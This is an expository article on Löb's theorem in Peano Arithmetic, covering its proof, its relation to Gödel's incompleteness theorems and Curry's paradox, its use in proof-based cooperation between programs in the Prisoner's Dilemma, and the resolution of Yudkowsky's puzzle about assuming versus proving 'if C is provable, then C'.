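# Löb's theorem and proof-based cooperation: why assuming "if C is provable, then C" does not prove C

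## Theories, provability and programs that read each other

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, concerns what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Leon Henkin raised the underlying question in 1952 and Martin Löb answered it in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. In game theory, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used the theorem to show that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a game where the standard analysis has both of them defect. The theorem also limits how far an agent that acts only on proofs can trust its own reasoning, or that of a successor it builds.

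### Theories and proofs

In logic, a theory is a fixed set of axioms with rules of inference. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", symbols for plus and times, and the usual logical vocabulary (not, and, or, if–then, for all, there exists, equals). The number 2 is written SS0.

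*Provability Logic* (Church, 2022) lists the axioms of PA. Six are elementary facts about numbers: zero is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, x + S(y) = S(x + y), and two similar equations for multiplication. The rest are instances of induction, one for each property that a formula of the language can express. If 0 has the property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given sentence is an axiom.

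A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The main rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and "if A then B". A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 goes roughly as follows. The addition axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), the axiom x + 0 = x gives S0 + 0 = S0, and substituting the second equation into the first gives S0 + S0 = SS0. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program can check one line by line.

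The notation PA ⊢ C means that PA has a proof of C.

### How a sentence about numbers can be about proofs

PA's language refers to numbers and has no words for sentences or proofs. Kurt Gödel got around this in 1931 by giving every sentence a number. In the scheme that Church uses, each symbol has a code, and a formula's number is the product of successive primes, each raised to the code of the corresponding symbol. If 0 has code 1 and the equals sign has code 3, the formula 0 = 0 gets the number 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so one can recover the formula from 270. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method turns the list into a single number.

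"The number p codes a proof of the sentence with number c" is now a relation between two numbers, and one that a machine can decide. PA is strong enough to mirror any relation of that kind. There is a formula Prf(p, c) which PA proves for each pair of numbers that stand in the relation, and refutes for each pair that do not. The sentence □C is short for "there is a number p such that Prf(p, c)", where c is the number of C. In plain words, C has a proof in PA. (The notation misleads a little, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns: C itself does not occur inside □C, only its code number does.)

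Confirming □C is much easier than refuting it. If C has a proof, PA can prove □C by checking the number that encodes that proof. If C has no proof, PA can show individually that each number does not encode one, but no finite set of these checks covers every number.

Truth, provability and □ are easy to run together, and a true sentence that PA cannot prove helps to pull them apart. Goodstein's theorem is one. Take a number, write it in base 2 (the exponents too), change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1. Then change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and carry on. From 3 the sequence goes 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it goes 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps climbing for a very long time. The theorem is that every such sequence nevertheless ends at 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Kirby and Paris showed that PA has no proof of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's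 *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* relates. Let C be Goodstein's theorem:

| | What kind of thing it is | With C = Goodstein's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| C is true | a claim about numbers | holds |
| PA ⊢ C | a claim, made from outside PA, that a proof exists | fails |
| □C | a sentence of arithmetic, which can itself be true or false | false |
| PA ⊢ □C | a claim, made from outside, that PA proves that sentence | fails |

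Replacing Goodstein's theorem with "1 + 1 = 2" would make all four rows positive, which is why everyday mathematics gives so little practice in telling them apart. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes the second row from the third by describing PA ⊢ C as an assertion made from outside PA and □C as a sentence PA can use in its own proofs. A proof inside PA may start from "suppose □C" whether or not C has a proof.

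### Three rules for □, and sentences that refer to themselves

Logicians usually work with three facts about □, called the derivability conditions, instead of handling the code numbers directly. Löb put these conditions into their now standard form.

1. **Necessitation.** If PA ⊢ C, then PA ⊢ □C. A proof of C has a number, and PA can verify that this number codes a proof of C.
2. **Distribution over implication.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Join a proof of A to a proof of A → B, add B as the last line, and the result is a proof of B.
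3. **Provability of provability.** PA ⊢ □C → □□C. PA can carry out, within itself, the argument that justifies necessitation.

The reasoning behind the third is short to describe, but carrying it out takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

Distribution and □C → □□C are sentences that PA proves, while necessitation is a rule for going from a theorem C to the theorem □C. Because the rule applies only to theorems, we cannot use it to infer □C from the truth of C or from the assumption that C. For example, if C is Goodstein's theorem, then C is true but PA does not prove it, so □C is false and so is C → □C.

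The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. So for any property that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property.

To construct a sentence that refers to itself, let φ(x) be the formula "when the formula with number x takes its own number as input, the resulting sentence has property F". Let ψ be the sentence that results when φ takes its own number as input. Then ψ holds exactly when that resulting sentence, which is ψ itself, has property F. Church compares this with a device of the philosopher W. V. Quine, which achieves self-reference in English without the word "I": "when preceded by its quotation is unprovable" when preceded by its quotation is unprovable.

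The classic application takes "is unprovable" as the property. The lemma then supplies a sentence G with

PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

People usually read G as "this sentence is unprovable". That reading is useful, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel's theorems, the lemma shows only that G and ¬□G have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, which makes ¬□G true and therefore G true.

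### Consistency and soundness

A theory is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theory is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency in PA's own language.

PA cannot prove that sentence if it is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the three conditions deliver it in a few lines:

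- PA ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥), from the equivalence that defines G.
- PA ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥), by necessitation and then distribution, used twice.
- PA ⊢ □G → □□G, by the third condition.
- PA ⊢ □G → □⊥, from the two lines before.
- PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, by turning the last line round.

If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which it cannot do unless it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□⊥. This also explains why PA cannot refute □C when C is Goodstein's theorem, even though □C is false. PA can prove that if it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including C, so a proof of ¬□C would yield a proof of ¬□⊥.

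Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns one particular formula, ¬□⊥. *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) gives a consistency proof in PA by treating consistency as a scheme instead of a single sentence. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem, and ¬□⊥ remains unprovable.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. For example, adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom gives an unsound theory, because it proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent. The new theory is still consistent, because it would contain a contradiction only if PA could prove ¬□⊥, which PA cannot do.

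No single sentence of PA expresses PA's soundness, because Alfred Tarski showed that the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Instead, the language has a separate soundness-style statement □C → C for each sentence C, meaning "if C is provable, then C". When C is ⊥, this statement is equivalent to ¬□⊥, PA's consistency statement, so PA cannot prove all of them. Löb's theorem determines exactly which ones PA can prove.

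The usual argument that PA is sound is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules lead from truths only to truths, so every line of every proof is true. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, points out that standard set theory can formalise the proof that the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms, and that much weaker assumptions would suffice. PA cannot formalise this argument because its language lacks the notion of truth that the argument needs.

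Some mathematicians have doubted that PA is consistent. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said in a 2010 lecture that he suspected someone might one day find an inconsistency in it. About a year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found one, but he withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently spotted an error. How convincing the ordinary argument for consistency is depends on what one already accepts. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) argues that anyone who accepts the natural numbers, and accepts that every arithmetical statement is either true or false, must conclude that all PA's theorems are true. A finitist, who does not accept that much, can still consider Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof from the 1930s, which relies instead on a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers.

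Chow's reply to the remaining doubt seems right. Every consistency proof assumes something, and a theory's proof of its own consistency would give no reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

Someone who trusts PA can express part of that trust by adding the axiom ¬□⊥. Barasz and colleagues call the resulting theory PA+1. It proves that PA is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA+1 as a further axiom gives PA+2, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

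### The Prisoner's Dilemma between readable programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game only by the order of its payoffs. From best to worst, a player's outcomes are defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. The numbers 3, 2, 0 and −1 fit that order. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

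| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so it is the dominant choice, but it lowers the other player's payoff by 3. If both players follow this reasoning, each gets 0, when each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The game is one-shot and the payoffs include everything the players care about, so they have no reputation to protect and no later round in which to retaliate.

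In a variant of this game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input, can run any computation on it, and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write the outcome as a single line of Python that runs program A on the source of B, runs program B on the source of A, and pairs the two outputs. The payoffs are unchanged, but each player now chooses a program instead of an action, and the opponent's action can depend on which program that is.

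The idea goes back at least to the 1980s, when the game theorist Ken Binmore modeled players as machines that exchange their code numbers before the game. Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz gave the setting its usual name, program equilibrium. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

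The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. A program does better if it cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program earn 2 each, and a player who submits anything else against it earns at most 0, so the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation. This equilibrium is fragile because a single irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment, is enough to make both defect, as Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

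A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run that code to see the output, but if both programs do only that, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

A program can instead decide whether to cooperate by searching for a proof that its opponent will. The same coding that turns proofs into numbers lets PA's language describe what a program outputs on a given input, whatever programming language it was written in, so "the opponent cooperates with this program" becomes a sentence of arithmetic. Critch and colleagues describe a brute-force search that checks every string of symbols up to some length, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a proof of that sentence. A program that cooperates only if such a search succeeds, as FairBot does, is unexploitable if the theory is sound, meaning that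 it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because a sound theory has no proof that a defector cooperates.

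## What Löb's theorem says and how it is proved

Gödel's sentence G is provably equivalent to its own unprovability, and a consistent theory has no proof of it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case. The diagonal lemma also supplies a sentence H with

PA ⊢ H ↔ □H,

which people usually read as "this sentence is provable". Does PA prove H or not?

In a note reprinted in Halbach and Visser's *The Henkin Sentence*, Henkin asked only whether such a sentence is provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable). Halbach and Visser suspect that he had already ruled out a refutation. If PA proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence, such as Goodstein's theorem, is unprovable in PA.

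The two remaining answers both look possible. Fenner (2007) points out in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* that H is true if it is provable and false if it is not, so neither answer would mean that PA proves a falsehood. The argument that settled the case of G doesn't help here, because a proof of G leads to both □G and ¬□G, whereas a proof of H leads to □H by both necessitation and the equivalence.

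Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Henkin supplied simple examples. One is the formula "x is provable, or x = q", where q is the number of the sentence that results from putting q for x. That sentence is provable because one of its alternatives is q = q, so the formula still picks out exactly the provable sentences. The formula "x is provable, and x ≠ r", with r chosen in the same way, also picks out exactly the provable sentences, but its self-referring sentence is refutable because it contains r ≠ r. In a review the next year, Henkin objected that these contrived formulas express something other than provability, even if they pick out the same sentences, and said that the question about the standard formula remained open.

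Martin Löb answered that question in a four-page paper, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955). He proved that H is provable, and so is every other sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability. The proof relies on a few conditions that the standard provability formula meets. The formula in Kreisel's refutable example fails one of them, distribution over implication. An earlier draft of the paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The referee suggested the general version that now carries Löb's name, and many years later Henkin confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

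### The theorem

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □C → C, then T ⊢ C.

T can be PA or any other theory for which the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions hold. C can be any sentence in T's language, and □ stands for provability in T. Henkin's question is a special case. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

The converse of the theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves C also proves "if A, then C" for any A. So T proves the soundness statement □C → C exactly when it proves C.

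This is surprising because □C → C looks much weaker than C. It seems to mean only that T does not prove C if C is false, and one might expect PA to prove this for every C without first proving or disproving C. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* gives two examples. The first is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who found a proof in PA of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could turn it into a proof of the conjecture. The second is that if PA proved "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", then PA would prove 1 + 2 = 5.

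### The proof, line by line

The proof uses a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L → C, roughly "if this sentence is provable, then C". Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then C" gives such an L for every C, true or false. The existence of L does not mean that L is provable. The table follows the layout in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, slightly shortened.

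| Line | T proves | Reason | Depends on the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → C) | diagonal lemma | no |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → C)) | necessitation, from 1 | no |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → C) | distribution, from 2 | no |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | distribution, from 3 | no |
| 5 | □L → □□L | provability of provability | no |
| 6 | □L → □C | from 4 and 5 | no |
| 7 | □C → C | **the hypothesis of the theorem** | yes |
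| 8 | □L → C | from 6 and 7 | yes |
| 9 | L | from 1 and 8 | yes |
| 10 | □L | **necessitation, from 9** | yes |
| 11 | C | from 8 and 10 | yes |

Lines 1 to 6 formalise a short argument about proofs. Suppose there is a proof of L. Since L is equivalent to □L → C, that proof extends to a proof of □L → C. Necessitation also turns the proof of L into a proof of □L. Modus ponens then gives a proof of C. So any proof of L yields a proof of C, and line 6 states this as a theorem of T. Löb's paper gives the argument first as reasoning about the theory and then as a derivation inside it.

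The steps before line 7 work for any sentence C, even a false one such as 1 + 2 = 5. The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 7, where it lets us infer C from □C. Line 8 is then the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so T proves L.

Line 10 applies necessitation to L, which depends on the hypothesis. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so this step is valid only because the hypothesis is that T *proves* □C → C. That makes line 7 a theorem, and therefore line 9 too. If line 7 were a temporary assumption inside a proof, the derivation would have to stop at line 9, which is why the table does not establish the formula (□C → C) → C.

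The proof uses nothing about arithmetic beyond the diagonal lemma and the three conditions. Löb's paper listed five conditions, but Halbach and Visser note that three are enough. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) first derived the theorem from the lemma and the three conditions in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. They then constructed an actual provability formula and verified that it meets the conditions. Their base theory is weaker than PA because it allows induction only for a simple kind of formula. Most of the work in such projects goes into constructing and verifying the provability formula, which requires defining formulas, proofs and their properties inside arithmetic.

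### What L amounts to

L looks mysterious, but a few more lines remove the self-reference. Line 6 is □L → □C. The reverse also holds: T proves C → (□L → C) by plain logic, hence C → L by line 1, hence □C → □L by necessitation and distribution. So □L and □C are provably equivalent, and replacing □L with □C in line 1 gives

T ⊢ L ↔ (□C → C).

L is therefore equivalent to the soundness-style statement for C. Line 6 then becomes

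T ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

Logicians call this the formalised version of Löb's theorem. It is the theorem stated and proved inside T, with no assumptions about C. It says that if "if C is provable, then C" is provable, then C is provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this principle first appeared in the notation of modal logic (the logic of operators like □) in a 1963 paper by Smiley that was about the logical basis of ethics and did not discuss arithmetic.

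Adding the principle to necessitation and distribution gives a logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. In GL, the third derivability condition follows from the other principles. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL yields every general law about provability in theories like PA that one can write with □ and the logical connectives.

GL also explains why Henkin's question has a definite answer. Suppose a sentence is equivalent to some condition on itself, and it occurs in that condition only inside a □. Dick de Jongh, Giovanni Sambin and Claudio Bernardi showed in the 1970s that all sentences meeting the same condition of this kind are provably equivalent, and de Jongh and Sambin showed that one of these sentences can always be written without self-reference. For Henkin's condition that sentence is 0 = 0, for Gödel's it is the consistency statement ¬□⊥, and for L's it is □C → C.

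*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) warns that the provability of a Henkin sentence in T does not establish its truth without further information about T. For example, adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives an unsound theory that proves □⊥ and, by necessitation, proves that □⊥ has a proof. The new theory therefore proves that □⊥ is equivalent to its own provability in that theory, as Henkin's condition requires.

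### The proof that Santa Claus exists

Löb's argument closely resembles a well-known piece of bad reasoning. The Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* sets it out more or less like this:

1. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists."
2. Suppose that S is true.
3. Then things are as S describes them: if S is true, then Santa Claus exists.
4. From 2 and 3, Santa Claus exists.
5. Steps 2 to 4 got from "S is true" to "Santa Claus exists". So, with no supposition left, if S is true, then Santa Claus exists.
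6. But that is just S. So S is true.
7. From 5 and 6, Santa Claus exists.

The same argument works for any other conclusion. This is Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, who published a version about properties in 1942. Löb's paper ends with a version about truth, which its referee, Henkin, had suggested. Peter Geach also published a version about truth in the same year as Löb's paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017). Löb pointed out that the argument never uses the word "not", unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

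If we replace "true" with "provable in T" and "Santa Claus exists" with C, S becomes L. The move from S to "S is true" in step 6 corresponds to the necessitation at line 10. The arguments differ at step 3, which moves from "S is true" to S. Its counterpart would be □L → L, which T does not prove in general. From □L, T gets only □(□L → C), so it reaches □C where the Santa Claus argument reaches "Santa Claus exists". Going from □C to C requires line 7, which is available only if the hypothesis holds for C. The paradox proves everything because inferring a sentence from its truth seems valid for every sentence, whereas T does not in general allow inferring a sentence from its provability.

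The paradox is usually taken to show that no consistent theory of this kind can contain a predicate "true" for which it proves "A is true if and only if A" for every sentence A of its own language. *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives this from Löb's theorem. Such a predicate would satisfy all three derivability conditions, so the theorem would apply to it. Since the theory proves "if A is true, then A" for every A, it would then prove every A. Some logicians keep the principle about truth and instead give up a rule of logic, such as the one that reduces "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B". This dispute does not affect Löb's theorem for PA, because PA uses classical logic and its language has no truth predicate.

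The philosopher Graham Priest is less comfortable with this division between a good argument and a bad one. In an essay for Inference (2021), Priest notes that on the usual view some instances of "A is true if and only if A" fail, whereas every instance of □C → C is true, even when it is unprovable. Priest argues that these instances seem true by the very meaning of "prove", since to prove something is to establish it, and that a good axiom system for arithmetic should therefore prove them. Some systems do prove all of them, along with every truth of arithmetic, but they also prove both G and ¬G. They avoid proving everything by using a logic in which modus ponens fails, so Löb's proof fails too. When Priest wrote, it was not known whether these systems prove Henkin's sentence.

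Giving up modus ponens to keep these implications is a drastic step, and the appeal to the meaning of "prove" is weaker than it looks. □C means only that some list of formulas ending in C follows T's rules, and if T is unsound, some of these lists end in falsehoods, whereas nobody can prove a falsehood in the everyday sense. The everyday notion also leads to the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Curry's paradox explains that the Santa Claus argument can be repeated in a theory that has a predicate for "provable in the informal sense", lets one infer A from "A is provable", and counts each of its own theorems as provable.

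### A contradiction in place of C

When C is ⊥, □C → C becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency statement ¬□⊥. Löb's theorem then implies that if T ⊢ ¬□⊥, then T ⊢ ⊥. In other words, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this time derived without the sentence G. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) shows that the same substitution in the formalised version gives T ⊢ □¬□⊥ → □⊥. So T proves that if it proved its own consistency, it would be inconsistent.

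Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's, and this may be the easiest way to see why it is true. Suppose T ⊢ □C → C, and add ¬C to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□C, "T does not prove C". T fails to prove C exactly when adding ¬C to T produces no contradiction, and T proves this equivalence. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that T proves C.

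*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* uses the same reasoning for a relative of Henkin's sentence that is provably equivalent to "this sentence is provable or refutable". Adding its negation to T gives a theory that proves the sentence is not provable in T, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so T proves the sentence.

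### Which soundness-style statements a theory can prove

Gödel had noticed part of this by 1933, when he remarked in a paper that a system containing arithmetic cannot prove "whatever is provable is true" as a general principle about itself, because the instance for ⊥ states the system's consistency. His remark left open whether PA could prove every instance except those for ⊥ and a few similar sentences. Löb's theorem rules this out, since PA proves □C → C for exactly those sentences C that it already proves.

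If C is 1 + 1 = 2, PA proves □C → C, but only because it proves C. If C is Goodstein's theorem, which is true but unprovable in PA, then □C → C is true, but PA cannot prove it. If C is 1 + 2 = 5, then □C → C is true provided PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that either. PA's inability to prove these implications is not evidence against it. Someone who believes that PA is sound should believe all three implications, but that belief goes beyond what PA proves. Adding the missing implications to PA as axioms, as in PA+1, gives a stronger theory, but Löb's theorem applies to that theory and its own □ too.

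The restriction matters in practice when someone knows that a proof exists but does not have it. Suppose a mathematician accepts only what PA proves, and a colleague announces a PA proof of C. If the colleague shares the proof, the mathematician can check it and accept C without assuming that PA is reliable. If the colleague establishes only that such a proof exists, the mathematician has only □C, and PA does not in general prove □C → C.

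*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that □ can stand for knowledge instead of provability, and that the theorem still holds if the conditions do. Consider a reasoner who draws all the consequences of what it believes, believes that it believes the things it does, and can form self-referring sentences like L, with all of this available to its own reasoning. Such a reasoner can believe "if I believe C, then C" only when it already believes C, so it cannot consistently believe this for every C. A program that acts on proofs in a fixed theory meets these conditions exactly. Human reasoners meet none of them perfectly, so it is unclear how far the result constrains human reasoning.

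Löb's theorem applies even when □C → C is proved without first proving C. Henkin's sentence H, for example, was built so that □H → H is provable, and nobody had a proof of H until Löb's theorem showed how to derive it from that implication.

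## Why assuming the statement is weaker than proving it

Löb's theorem derives C from a *proof* of □C → C. It is tempting to shorten this to "□C → C implies C", but the shorter version is false. In August 2008 Yudkowsky published a puzzle alongside the cartoon proof in which the shorter version leads to 2 = 1. It goes roughly like this:

1. By the deduction theorem, if assuming A enables us to prove B, then A → B is a theorem.
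2. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C.
3. So (□C → C) → C is a theorem, for every C.
4. In ordinary logic, (X → Y) → Y implies ¬X → Y. So ¬□C → C, for every C. In other words, every statement that lacks a proof is true.
5. The statement 2 = 1 lacks a proof.
6. Therefore 2 = 1.

Step 4 is valid, though it confused several readers. In logic, X → Y means only "X is false or Y is true". If X is false, X → Y holds automatically, and (X → Y) → Y then gives Y. One reader took the "if" differently and asked how anyone could prove that 6 *would* be prime if PA proved it, when PA proves no such thing. Larry D'Anna, who gave the fullest solution in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, replied that the implication is about what is the case, not what would be. Standard set theory proves "if PA proves that 6 is prime, then 6 is prime", along with every other implication of this kind.

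Other readers blamed step 5, because PA cannot prove that 2 = 1 lacks a proof (unless PA is inconsistent). They are right about what PA cannot prove, but if PA is sound, the mistake comes before step 5. PA proves that 2 ≠ 1, so if it also proved ¬□(2 = 1) → 2 = 1, it would prove □(2 = 1), the statement that PA is inconsistent. PA could prove this statement and still be consistent, but the statement would then be false, so PA would not be sound.

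### What the deduction theorem requires

Write PA + A for the theory whose axioms are those of PA and the sentence A. The deduction theorem is then:

If PA + A ⊢ B, then PA ⊢ A → B.

We can turn a proof of B in PA + A into a proof of A → B in PA by putting "A →" in front of every line and filling in some small steps. The line A becomes A → A, which is a logical truth. An axiom X of PA becomes A → X, which follows from X. Where the old proof went from X and X → Y to Y, the new proof has A → X and A → (X → Y), which together give A → Y. Conversely, if PA proves A → B, then PA + A proves B by modus ponens.

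D'Anna called the deduction theorem a technical lemma. Mathematicians routinely assume X, derive Y and conclude "if X, then Y" without citing the theorem. It confirms that formal proofs allow this reasoning.

The construction handles axioms and the rules of logic, which are all that a proof in PA uses. No line of such a proof comes from an earlier line by necessitation, because necessitation is a fact about PA that we prove from outside PA.

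### Two answers to the puzzle

Löb's theorem and the input that the deduction theorem needs look similar:

- Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C.
- Needed for step 3: PA + (□C → C) ⊢ C.

D'Anna's first answer was that the puzzle confuses assuming □C → C with proving it. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □C → C, then PA also proves C. The theorem gives no way to derive C in a theory that merely has □C → C as an extra axiom.

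*Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) derives a constructive version of Löb's theorem, which provides a computable function that turns a proof of □C → C into a proof of C. If C is 2 = 1, then □C → C is true (assuming that PA is consistent), but it has no proof in PA, so there is nothing to give the function as input.

Yudkowsky wanted a more exact answer, one that names the step that fails. PA proves every step of the cartoon proof, so he asked why the same steps can't be carried out in the theory PA + (□C → C). The hypothesis would be an axiom there, the steps would seem to end with C, and the deduction theorem would then apply legitimately.

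It is step 8 in Yudkowsky's numbering, the necessitation at line 10 of the table in the previous section. IssaRice writes out the attempt in full in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*. Let R stand for □C → C.

The proof still works up to line 9. PA + R proves everything PA proves, and line 7 can use R as an axiom, so PA + R ⊢ L. Line 10 requires PA + R ⊢ □L. But □ means provability in PA, and our proof of L uses R. By the deduction theorem, PA itself proves R → L. Necessitation then gives □(R → L), and distribution gives □R → □L. To get □L we would need □R, and having R as an axiom of PA + R does not show that PA can prove R.

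One of the 2008 readers wondered whether Yudkowsky meant □ to stand for provability in PA + R rather than in PA. Line 10 would then be correct, because PA + R can verify its own proofs just as PA can. But line 7 would have to be "if PA + R proves C, then C", which the axiom R does not justify because it covers only proofs in PA.

D'Anna concluded that both answers are correct, and they agree. Löb's theorem has the form "if PA proves this, then PA proves that" because its proof uses necessitation, which applies only to theorems. Another reader objected that explaining how someone misused a theorem shouldn't require examining its proof. That seems right for step 3 of the puzzle, since D'Anna's first answer is enough to show that the step doesn't follow. The failure at line 10 explains why we can't fill the gap by repeating Löb's proof. Neither answer rules out that PA + R proves C in some other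 way, and for some sentences C it does.

### Necessitation under an assumption

Necessitation fails, for example, in PA+1, the theory that adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA. If we could apply necessitation to this axiom, PA+1 would prove □¬□⊥. But PA proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, as the previous section showed, so PA+1 refutes □¬□⊥. In other words, PA+1 proves that its extra axiom has no proof in PA.

*Löb's Lemma*, a blog post that reorganises the proof of Löb's theorem, warns against this mistake. The warning was added after a reader pointed out that if we could assume P, infer □P by necessitation and then apply the deduction theorem, P → □P would be a theorem for every P. The author agreed that necessitation and the deduction theorem can't be combined freely, and gave PA's consistency as an example.

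The same difficulty led some logicians to say that the deduction theorem fails for modal logic. Hakli and Negri (2012), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic*, attribute the apparent failure to a careless definition of "derivable from assumptions". If we allow necessitation only for lines that depend on no assumption, the deduction theorem holds in its usual form. They compare this restriction with a familiar one on "for all". From the assumption that n is even, we may not infer that every number is even. Otherwise we could discharge the assumption and conclude that if n is even, so is every number.

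Necessitation still works under some assumptions, namely those that imply their own provability. Suppose that PA ⊢ A → □A. If PA + A proves B, then PA proves A → B, and therefore □A → □B. Since PA + A proves A, it also proves □A, and so □B.

Any sentence of the form □X is safe to assume, because the third derivability condition, □X → □□X, lets PA infer from □X that □X is provable. PA generally cannot make the same inference from R, the sentence □C → C. R can be true simply because C has no proof in PA, and if PA is consistent, it cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof in PA.

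### The internal form of the theorem

The valid way to put Löb's theorem into a single formula is the formalised version from the previous section, which we can also call its internal form:

PA ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

*Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) lists it as a background fact about consistent extensions of PA whose axioms a simple kind of program can recognise.

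Let I be the internal form, □R → □C. *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives I in another way, by applying Löb's theorem to I itself.

- Suppose □I and □R.
- The third condition turns □R into □□R.
- Distribution, applied to □I, gives □□R → □□C, so we have □□C.
- Distribution, applied to □R, gives □□C → □C, so we have □C.

From □I we derived □R → □C, which is the statement I. So □I → I is a theorem of PA, and by Löb's theorem, I is too.

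The derivation makes two assumptions, and it is valid because both begin with □. We cannot apply necessitation to an assumption, but the third condition lets us infer □□A from an assumption □A. We can use Löb's theorem in the same way in general. To prove a sentence, we suppose that it is provable, derive the sentence, and discharge the supposition. We apply the theorem only after PA has proved the resulting implication with no assumptions left.

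Yudkowsky's puzzle has a correct counterpart. By plain logic, ¬□C implies □C → C. Necessitation and distribution turn this into □¬□C → □(□C → C), and the internal form then gives

PA ⊢ □¬□C → □C.

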